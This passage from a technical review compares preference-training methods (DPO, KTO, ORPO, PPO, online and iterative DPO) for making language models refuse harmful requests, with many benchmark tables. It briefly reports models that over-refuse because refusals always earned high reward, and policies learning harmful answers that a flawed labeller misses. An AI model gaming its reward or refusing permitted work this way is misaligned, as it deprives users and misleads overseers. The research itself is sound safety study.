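Changing the labels while keeping DPO also had a larger effect than changing the loss to IPO. Yang and colleagues replaced the dataset's either-or labels with probabilities from a reward model trained to recognise harm. On LLaMA-3-8B, the average share of harmful answers on the outside test sets fell from 28.8% to 17.3% according to one judge and from 16.9% to 7.0% according to the other. The reward model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so most of this information was already in the data, but single comparisons don't convey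 it well.

### KTO, ORPO and reinforcement learning

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, doesn't need pairs. Each response has its own label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss for a response with log-ratio $r$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))] & \text{if desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))] & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

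where $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example. A falling log-ratio for a safe response increases this loss, even if the harmful response falls faster. KTO therefore discourages the displacement that DPO and IPO overlook. It can also use plain safety labels, on which the BeaverTails annotators agreed far more often than on comparisons. However, a team that simply splits preference pairs and calls every chosen response desirable will label many unsafe PKU-SafeRLHF responses that way.

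ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, drops the reference model and adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\ln\sigma\big(\ln\omega_w-\ln\omega_l\big),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $\omega_w$ and $\omega_l$ are the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. The first term makes the chosen response more likely in absolute terms, which also works against displacement. But if the chosen response is unsafe, this term teaches the model to write it. The effect can be large. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K raised LLaMA-3-8B's average share of harmful answers from 46% to 64% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 23% to 62%.

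Janiak and colleagues compared DPO with KTO, ORPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used with a separate reward model. They used the same training data and test sets as in their DPO run described earlier, with PKU-SafeRLHF as the in-distribution set. The table gives false acceptance rates at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Model and loss | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
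|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| LLaMA-7B, ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2, DPO | 7.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2, KTO | 1.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2, ORPO | 10.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

On LLaMA-7B, the four losses gave results within 7 points of each other on the in-distribution prompts, but their results on DataAdvisor ranged from 2% to 46%. Testing only on prompts from the training source would have made the choice of loss seem to matter little.

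The ranking also depended on the model. DPO was much safer than KTO on LLaMA-7B but much less safe on Qwen2. Only ORPO ranked the same on both models. It came last, which Janiak and colleagues attribute to its fine-tuning term. Their general conclusion that PPO and DPO are the safest fits the LLaMA-7B results but not the Qwen2 results, for which they report no PPO run.

These comparisons have the same problem with settings. DPO used $\beta=0.1$ and KTO $\beta=0.5$, and PPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO. Different losses need different settings, but the researchers tuned only PPO's penalty, so the other methods may not have performed as well as they could. With every preference loss, the models refused about 5% or less of the harmless prompts. However, those prompts were ordinary instructions, and a model can answer them and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

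The training objectives also had different side effects on conciseness. Before preference training, the judge rated 66% of the LLaMA-7B model's answers to ordinary in-distribution prompts at least as concise as the reference answers, at a temperature of 0.1. This share fell to 49% with DPO and 43% with KTO, but stayed at about 65% with PPO and ORPO.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. Like PPO, GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and it scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Two of their tests concern summaries and helpful answers. In the third, on safety, they trained base models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of responses that OpenAI's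 moderation tool did not flag.

They also tried synthetic pairs for the violence prompts. A larger model wrote the chosen responses, and the dataset's original responses became the rejected ones. The safety scores for three of the losses on OLMo-3-7B were:

| Loss | Real cybercrime pairs: cybercrime test | Real cybercrime pairs: violence test | Synthetic violence pairs: cybercrime test | Synthetic violence pairs: violence test |
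|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 65.7% | 61.6% | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 47.7% | 41.9% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 46.3% | 46.6% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

Before any training, the model scored 35.9% on cybercrime and 48.2% on violence. With the real pairs, only KTO improved the score on violence. ORPO lowered it, as one might expect if many of the chosen responses were unsafe. With the synthetic pairs, the three losses gave almost the same results, and their safety gains on violence carried over nearly completely to cybercrime.

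Fine-tuning before preference training also affected the results. When the researchers applied KTO directly to the base Llama-3.1-8B, the model's safety score on violence rose to 70.5%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the cybercrime data, the score after KTO was 35.5%, barely above the untrained model's 32.9%.

Karouzos and colleagues found that training on synthetic pairs makes a model's summaries much less varied. The moderation tool checks only whether a text looks harmful, so a score near 100% doesn't show that the answers were useful. Still, changing the training data raised the scores on violence by 34 to 54 points, while changing the loss made a difference of at most 20 points with the real pairs and less than 1 point with the synthetic ones.

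## Training on the model's own new responses: online and iterative DPO

Online and iterative DPO keep the DPO loss but replace the fixed preference pairs with new ones, made by having a labeller compare responses the model writes during training. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, repeated rounds raised a model's safety rate to almost 100%. But these rounds also used a new labeller, and cleaner offline pairs achieved most of the same gain. The method works less well when the labeller makes many mistakes, or when the model rarely writes the kind of answer it needs to learn.

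### From one batch to the next

Online DPO needs prompts, a starting model, a reference model and a labeller that can judge new responses on demand. The labeller is usually a reward model or another language model, because people would be too slow.

In each training step, the current policy generates two responses to every prompt in a small batch. The labeller marks one response in each pair as chosen, and the DPO loss on these pairs determines the parameter update. The updated policy then generates the responses for the next batch.

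Iterative DPO trains the model on its own new responses in larger rounds than online DPO does. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a common version. Developers first train a preference model on an existing dataset. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt, and the preference model picks the best and the worst as a pair. Developers train the policy on all of these pairs with ordinary DPO before it writes more responses, usually to a new set of prompts.

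The main variants differ in who writes the responses and when:

| Training | Who writes the responses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, existing dataset | Other models or people | Before training |
| Offline, self-generated pairs | The starting model | Once, before training |
| Iterative DPO | The latest policy | At the start of each round |
| Online DPO | The current policy | At every step |

Training on self-generated pairs is therefore the same as the first round of iterative DPO. The pairs match the model's behaviour at first, but match it less and less as training changes the model.

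Some recipes also replace the reference model with the latest policy between rounds, which changes training even if the pairs stay the same. Suppose training has widened a pair's log-ratio gap to 50. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss is about 0.007, and the pair has almost no further effect on the model. If the current policy becomes the new reference, the gap returns to 0, the loss returns to 0.69, and the pair affects the model as strongly as it did at the start. Under IPO with $\tau=0.1$, each new reference allows the gap to grow by another 5. The staged curriculum of Kumar and colleagues updates its reference this way but doesn't collect new responses, so it isn't an online method.

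Repeated reference updates also weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that if each of $K$ rounds reaches its optimum, the final policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Four rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are then equivalent to one run at $\beta=0.025$. With enough rounds, the policy always gives the response with the highest reward. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original reference.

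### Online IPO

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* made the same change to IPO. The current policy generates both responses, a preference model labels them, and the loss pulls their log-ratio gap towards IPO's usual target.

This changes the policy that training is aiming for. In offline IPO, the best policy depends on how often each response would beat those of a fixed comparison policy $\mu$. In online IPO, the policy competes with itself, so $\pi$ takes the place of $\mu$:

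$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\succ\pi)-p(y'\succ\pi)}{\tau}$$

A policy that satisfies this equation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no other policy would do better against it, given the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

For example, suppose a model can answer the burglary prompt with a helpful refusal, a curt refusal or instructions, and annotators always prefer them in that order. If 90% of the responses in a fixed dataset are instructions and each refusal makes up 5%, both refusals win almost all their comparisons. Their win rates differ by only 5 percentage points, so with $\tau=0.1$ the best gap between them is 0.5. Once an online policy has stopped giving instructions and writes each refusal half the time, refusals are compared only with refusals. Their win rates then differ by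 50 points, and the best gap is 5. Online IPO can therefore make finer distinctions among the answers a model currently gives, but it trains little on harmful answers once they become rare.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Training on offline pairs can only correct responses that resemble those in the dataset. If training makes a new kind of harmful answer more likely, no pair contains that answer as a rejected response. In online training, the responses sampled from the policy will start to include it, and the labeller can then reject it.

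Researchers describe this problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those that a trained policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared the coverage that different methods need. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy,

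$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO and IPO have no performance guarantee without global coverage, even if they fit the data well. Global coverage means that the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$ for some constant $C$.

Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. If a policy's implicit rewards for these two are both 0.05 too low, the DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on their difference. But with $\beta=0.1$, each response has only $e^{-0.05/0.1}$, or 61%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 39% goes to the third response, about which the data contain no information. Xu and colleagues' toy example, described earlier, shows the same flaw but requires annotators who always agree, while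 this one also works when they sometimes disagree.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, meaning the data only has to cover policies fairly close to the reference model. It measures the KL penalty on responses the policy itself writes, so the penalty reflects any new kinds of response the policy starts to produce. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

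The theorem only shows what can go wrong in the worst case. A real language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but $C$ can be so large that the guarantee is useless. Local coverage can be poor too. Song and colleagues leave methods that label new responses during training, such as online DPO, to future work, so their proof applies directly to PPO-style training but only by analogy to online DPO.

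HyPO applies the DPO loss to fixed preference pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. New responses can therefore help even when nobody compares them, because they can be used to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The experiments did not measure safety.

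### How each round can improve the next

Kim and colleagues analysed on-policy DPO and argued that the first batch of pairs moves the policy somewhat closer to the target, the best policy under the true preferences. The improved policy then generates responses more like the target's, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons, and so on.

They use a number $C$ that is larger when the starting model's responses reveal less about the target. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, offline training on the starting model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of

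$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting model. If $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and one ignores constants and some logarithmic factors, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs and on-policy training about 4,000.

Both methods need around $C$ pairs before they can learn much. If an unsafe model almost never refuses, the labeller will rarely have a refusal to choose, even with on-policy sampling. The proof also assumes a simple class of policies and a labeller whose choices follow the true preferences exactly.

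Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling new responses in a summarisation experiment. They trained a Pythia model of about a billion parameters for five rounds, with new responses each round. They trained a comparison model, starting from the same Pythia model, five times on the pairs from the first round. In both cases, the responses came from the model itself and the same reward model labelled them. The model trained on new responses kept improving, while the comparison model stopped improving early and then got worse.

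The effect was similar but smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised its length-corrected win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed pairs. After the first round, the on-policy version was still behind, at 39.8%. Neither experiment tested harmful requests.

### Reusing online data offline

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether online training works better only because it produces a larger variety of responses. They saved the data from an online run and used them for offline training.

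The study compared online and offline IPO with the same loss on four datasets, including Anthropic's harmlessness data. An 11-billion-parameter preference model was trained to serve as the ground truth and relabelled each dataset. The offline policy learned directly from these labels, while the online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's new responses. Both methods therefore started from the same preference information. The main experiments used policies with 770 million parameters.

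At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons judged by the large preference model. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, though by less on the harmlessness data than on summarisation or helpfulness. These win rates were measured on prompts from the training set, so they don't show how many harmful requests either policy would answer.

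Tang and colleagues then saved all the pairs from the online runs, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Although this policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, it did little better than a policy from ordinary offline training. The exception was a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it nearly matched the online policy. When the researchers kept the pairs in their original order, the new policy went through the same updates as the online one, as expected.

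The order of the pairs matters because each pair is most useful when the model is likely to write the responses in it. A little shuffling did not worsen the results, which suggests that iterative DPO can keep much of the benefit without sampling at every step. However, with a simpler loss that only makes the preferred response more likely, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

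Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. The researchers had a fully trained online policy write both responses in every pair, but a new model trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, even though that model wrote worse answers. This fits the *More is Less* experiments, in which models became safer when trained on their own responses than when trained on GPT-4o's.

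The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies but were worse at telling good responses from bad ones. They ranked about half of the original pairs correctly, or slightly fewer, while the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. A developer who chose between the two methods by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would probably choose the wrong one.

Part of the advantage of online and iterative methods may come from the separate preference model they usually have, which offline DPO lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this contributes. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on HH-RLHF prompts and used a larger reward model as the standard. Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of iterative DPO reached 72.7%. They then trained a preference model on the original pairs and used its estimated probabilities as labels for the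 same pairs. This offline method reached 68.0%, closing about half of the gap without new responses.

The preference model was trained on the same data as the policy, but it was more accurate on new responses than a DPO-trained policy. Its probabilities also distinguish slight preferences from clear ones, which binary labels do not. Iterative DPO took 2.7 hours in this experiment, compared with 0.9 hours for offline DPO.

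### What the rounds contributed to safety

Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO on safety in 2024, alongside the offline Llama-2-7B runs described earlier. They started with the version fine-tuned on safe responses. The model generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on the labelled responses. Each later round started from the latest model and also used it as the reference model.

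Helpfulness in the table is a reward model's score relative to Beaver, a model released by the team behind the training data, so a negative number means less helpful than Beaver:

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
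| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The fairest baseline for the first round is the offline run at 71.8%, because both started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses. The first round did 15 points better, but it used both new responses from the model and a reward model's labels in place of the original ones. Relabelling the old responses with the reward model would separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a run.

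Other evidence suggests that the labels could account for much of the gain. When Yang, Tao and colleagues replaced either-or labels with a reward model's probabilities, LLaMA-3-8B's share of harmful answers fell by 10 to 12 percentage points without generating new responses. They used a different model and test, so the result is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

The second round added another 13 points, but it used a new reference model and gave the policy more training, as well as changing the responses again. Iterative DPO improved only slightly on the best offline run, reaching 99.9% compared with 95.8% for the fully cleaned offline data. With Llama 1, the figures were 100% and 93.1%. A team with good safety labels could therefore get most of the benefit by removing uninformative pairs from its existing data.

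Iterative DPO was also much less helpful than PPO, possibly because the model refused or gave evasive answers more often, though the helpfulness score alone can't show this. When Xu and colleagues trained PPO on only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, helpfulness fell to −8.04 and the model often refused to answer. The reward model had been trained only to judge safety, so refusals always earned a high reward.

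The experiment also measured safety rates on prompts from the same dataset as the training data, using a judge model that the dataset's creators had trained. It therefore doesn't show whether safety gains from iterative DPO carry over to other harmful requests better than those from offline DPO.

Janiak and colleagues did test outside prompts. On these, PPO, which trains on the policy's own responses, had no consistent advantage over offline DPO, so generating new responses during training doesn't by itself make a model safer.

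### A newer test with small models

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) compared repeated training on a model's own responses with training on a fixed safety dataset. They used four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. First, they removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers from BeaverTails.

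Their method, Self-MOA, also generates new prompts. One helper model expands known harmful requests and another disguises their purpose. The model being trained writes several responses to each disguised request, and two automatic judges score them for safety and helpfulness. After collecting about 1,000 preference pairs, the researchers train the model with a version of DPO that combines both scores, giving safety 99% of the weight. They then attack the updated model and repeat the cycle, for five to eight rounds depending on the model.

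The comparison models were trained with the same loss on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs from the Peking University group's data. Self-MOA used a sixth to an eleventh as many pairs. Its average safety score was 17.1% better than the comparison models' on six sets of harmful prompts, and 12.3% better on SALAD-Bench, a larger safety benchmark. People who rated a sample of the answers also preferred Self-MOA for safety, but by a smaller margin of 7.9%. These percentages are relative changes in average scores, so they don't mean the model answered 17.1% fewer harmful requests.

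Helpfulness on the harmful prompts was 6.75% lower than for the comparison models. This may partly reflect appropriate refusals, since a judge can score dangerous instructions as helpful. Helpfulness was about the same on two sets of harmless prompts.

The result supports adaptive training as a whole. It doesn't show that the model's own responses caused the gain, because Self-MOA also used different prompts and labels, and attacks aimed at each model's weaknesses. Isolating the effect of the responses would have required the same prompts and judges for both versions.

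### When the labeller is wrong

A wrong label in a fixed dataset affects one pair, but an automatic labeller with a blind spot repeats its mistake on every response of the same kind. For instance, if it rates harmful instructions as safe when they are written as a story, the policy learns to write more of them, and the labeller then rates those as safe too. Kim and colleagues point out that on-policy training fits the policy to the labeller's preferences, even if the developer wanted something else.

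Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels by randomly reversing some of the preferences in their HH-RLHF experiment. The preference model for iterative DPO learned from the same noisy data as offline DPO. The average win rates were:

| Share of labels reversed | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
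| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

Iterative DPO still finished ahead of offline DPO when 30% of the labels were reversed, but with 45% reversed, each round made the model worse. The final model won 17% of comparisons with its starting model, while the offline version won 52%. This is an extreme case, since labels this bad contain almost no information, but it shows that repeated rounds can amplify a labeller's errors as well as its good judgements.

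The labeller can also become less reliable during training. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the small preference model became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less similar to that model's training data. The online policies' win rates rose and then fell as training continued, but stayed higher than those of the offline policies.

For safety training, the judge that labels the pairs shouldn't be the only one that scores the finished model. If that judge misses some kind of harmful answer, the policy may learn to give such answers, and its test score will still improve. Saha and colleagues reduced this risk by using separate judges for training and testing and having people check some of the answers.

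### When a model's own responses are less useful

A model teaches itself most about refusing when it sometimes refuses and sometimes doesn't. If it answers a harmful request harmfully with probability $p$, two independent responses form a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

At $p=50\%$, half of the pairs have this contrast. At 94%, the rate of the least safe starting models in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, only 11% do. At 3%, typical of a fairly safe model, 6% do, and nearly all the other pairs contain two refusals. Razin and colleagues showed earlier that training on such pairs can make a model refuse less.

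Sampling eight responses per prompt raises the chance of getting at least one of each kind to 39% for the unsafe model and 22% for the safe one. These figures assume that $p$ is the same for every prompt. But a model tends to refuse some requests every time and answer others every time, so useful pairs are probably rarer.

A team can discard pairs whose responses don't clearly differ in safety, but it will have less and less data as the model improves. It can also generate harder prompts, as Self-MOA does. But Saha and colleagues warn that their results may differ for models that already have safety training, because they removed that training before every experiment.

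Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the best source of responses also depends on the model. They gave three models two rounds of DPO, using either existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset or the model's own. The same preference model labelled both. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Responses used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
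|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing, one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, improved more when both rounds used its own responses. Zephyr did better when it was trained first on existing responses and then on its own. Phi-2 got slightly worse when the first round used its own responses, regardless of which responses the second round used.

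Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied examples at first, to learn what people prefer, and high-quality examples later. Its own responses become good enough to train on only in the second stage. Xu and colleagues found something similar on programming problems, where models performed worse after iterative DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning. Automatic tests labelled the programs almost perfectly, so bad labels can't explain the failure. But the models often failed to write any correct program, so the researchers had to take the chosen response from the dataset.

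Developers disagree about how to combine the two kinds of data. According to Sun and colleagues, some recipes use the model's own responses from the start, while others begin with an existing dataset. Beginning with an existing dataset seems more promising for an unsafe model that seldom refuses, because the model could learn to produce some safe answers from existing refusals before training on its own responses. Xu and colleagues similarly fine-tuned their model on safe responses before the first round.

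The comparison by Sun and colleagues and the Llama-3 experiments by Kim and colleagues measure only general chat quality. Neither reports harmful response rates after each stage, so they can't show whether an early offline stage or a later online stage improves safety more. A model could become safer in one stage and lose some of that safety in the next, and testing only the finished model wouldn't reveal this.

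## Larger models and other model families

Larger models are often safer than smaller ones at release, but they don't reliably gain more from the same preference training. In the few experiments that compare sizes, a model's family and earlier safety training mattered at least as much as its parameter count. It helps to measure separately how safe a model is at release, how much further training improves it, and how many harmless requests it refuses afterwards, because a large model can do well on one and badly on another.

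### Released models of different sizes

Before training their four models, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested them on disguised harmful requests. On the two harder test sets, the larger models (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) were clearly safer than the smaller ones (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B).

A wider comparison gives less support to the idea that larger models are safer. For *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 released models and combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100. Overall scores rose steeply with model size up to about 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. They suggest that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that beyond that size its developer's training choices matter more.

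The overall score also covers matters such as factual accuracy and secure code, however. The three scores closest to preference training for safety follow a different pattern. Higher is better in every column:

| Model | Safety on harmful requests | Resistance to jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 94.8 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 96.3 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
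| Qwen3.5, 4B | 85.2 | 98.6 | 78.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 93.8 | 53.5 | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 93.2 | 49.2 | 90.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 92.7 | 48.0 | 94.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 97.0 | 67.6 | 81.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.6 | 55.4 | 90.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 94.1 | 47.8 | 94.0 | 74.0 |

In all three families, the largest model scored lower than the smallest on harmful requests, though by only about a point in Gemma. Resistance to jailbreaks fell with size in Gemma and Llama but rose sharply in Qwen3.5 between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The safety score dropped by 11 points between the same two Qwen models, so they may differ in training as well as size. The score for answering harmless requests was the only one that was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in every family.

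Part of the decline in jailbreak resistance may be due to larger models' greater ability. One of the three jailbreak tests hides the request in a code such as Base64 or a substitution cipher. A small model that can't decode the request can't help with it, so it may appear safe.

Training can affect safety scores more than these differences in size. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a safety score of 73.4, compared with 96.6 for the ordinary version. This 23-point gap is about twice the largest gap between two sizes of the same family in the table.

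Deniz and colleagues also tested a few open models above 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model scored 98.2 on harmful requests and 91.9 on jailbreaks, compared with 97.5 and 87.7 for the 20-billion-parameter model, and it answered slightly fewer harmless requests. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored within a point of the 27-billion-parameter version on all three measures. These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show how much a model of either size would gain from a given set of preference pairs.

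### The same pairs, different families

When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues applied DPO to their four models, the safety gain depended mostly on the model family. The Llama models became the safest after very little training. After 1,000 preference pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nine times its size.

The researchers found no explanation in the developers' technical reports. Each developer had trained its models on more than 15 trillion tokens of text and had used DPO before release.

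Other experiments show similar differences between families. After plain DPO on Kumar and colleagues' cleaned pairs, the average harmful response rate was 10% for Yi-1.5-9B, 22% for Llama-3-8B and 38% for Qwen3-8B. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one DPO recipe on three models and found that Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B both handled unfamiliar harmful requests less well than Llama 3.1 8B.

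The Egida results are less informative about size, because the researchers changed the training settings along with it. They used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 8 for the small models, and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 64 for the large ones. One pass through 4,000 pairs would then give a small model 500 updates and a large model about 63, with a learning rate ten times as high. These two changes roughly offset each other:

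$$500\times10^{-7}=5\times10^{-5},\qquad 62.5\times10^{-6}\approx6\times10^{-5}$$

The runs still aren't equivalent, because a few large steps, each averaged over many pairs, can produce a different model than many small, noisy steps do. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the same settings and are almost the same size, so they give the cleanest comparison between families. The contrast between the small Llama and the large Qwen is more striking but less controlled.

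The training data also differed between models. Each model's rejected responses were its own unsafe answers, so the content and number of pairs depended on how the model behaved before preference training.

### Qwen3 at three sizes

Kumar and colleagues kept more of the recipe constant. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same cleaned preference data and with the same settings. At each size they compared plain DPO with their staged curriculum, which moves from easier to harder pairs. The table shows how many percentage points lower the harmful response rate and the attack success rate were with the curriculum:

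| Model size | Lower harmful response rate | Lower attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.6 points | 5 points |
| 4B | 13 points | about 26 points |
| 8B | 29 points | about 26 points |

The curriculum's harmful response rate stayed between 2% and 8% at all three model sizes, while plain DPO's rate rose with size. Adding the difference between the two methods to the curriculum's rate gives plain DPO a rate of at most 10% at 1.7 billion parameters and 15% to 21% at 4 billion. At 8 billion, its rate was 33%. For attacks, the same calculation gives plain DPO about 13% to 17% on the smallest model and 34% to 39% on the other two.

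These rates were measured after training, so they don't show that DPO improved the larger models less. Kumar and colleagues don't give starting rates for the two smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 89%, and plain DPO removed almost two thirds of its harmful answers. If the smallest model had started at 40%, for instance, a fall to 10% would have been a smaller improvement in percentage points than the 8-billion-parameter model's, even though the smallest model ended up safer.

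The results also come from a single training run per method and size, and this family's results vary considerably between runs. In the main experiment, which averaged three runs on a slightly smaller training set, Qwen3-8B had a harmful response rate of 13% with the curriculum, compared with 4% in the size experiment. That was still 25 points lower than the 38% for plain DPO, but it was outside the range of 2% to 8%. If the 4-billion-parameter model varies as much between runs, chance could account for a good part of its 13-point difference.

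One developer removed the built-in safeguards from the two smaller starting models and another removed them from the largest, possibly in a different way or to a different degree. This also complicates comparisons with the largest model. But the same developer modified the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter models, and plain DPO did worse on the larger of those two as well.

Kumar and colleagues trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and learns small additions to them. They used the same rank at every model size and made additions to only two components of each layer. Fixed-rank additions make up a smaller share of a larger model, which might make it harder for DPO to change how that model behaves. Training all the parameters could give a different trend. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and that the trend they observed may not continue beyond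 8 billion parameters.

Because the safeguards were removed, the experiment also measures how well DPO teaches safety almost from scratch. When Kumar and colleagues applied plain DPO to the original Qwen3-8B, with its safeguards intact, the model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of AdvBench requests, 5.3% of SORRY-Bench requests and no HEx-PHI requests. The model's earlier safety training therefore affected the final result more than any change of model size in the experiment.

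### A stronger model that DPO made less safe

A more capable model may also gain less because it has outgrown its training data. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its benchmark has 455 pairs of an image and a harmless-sounding question. The answer is dangerous only if the model overlooks something in the picture. A hypothetical example is a question about cleaning a bathroom faster, with a photo that shows bleach next to an ammonia-based cleaner.

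The researchers trained models with DPO on two public sets of safety preferences for images, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V. Two judge models then assessed whether each answer recognised the hazard. The table gives the share of cases in which it didn't:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 67.5% |
| DPO on SPA-VL | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| DPO on BeaverTails-V | 70.5% | 78.7% |

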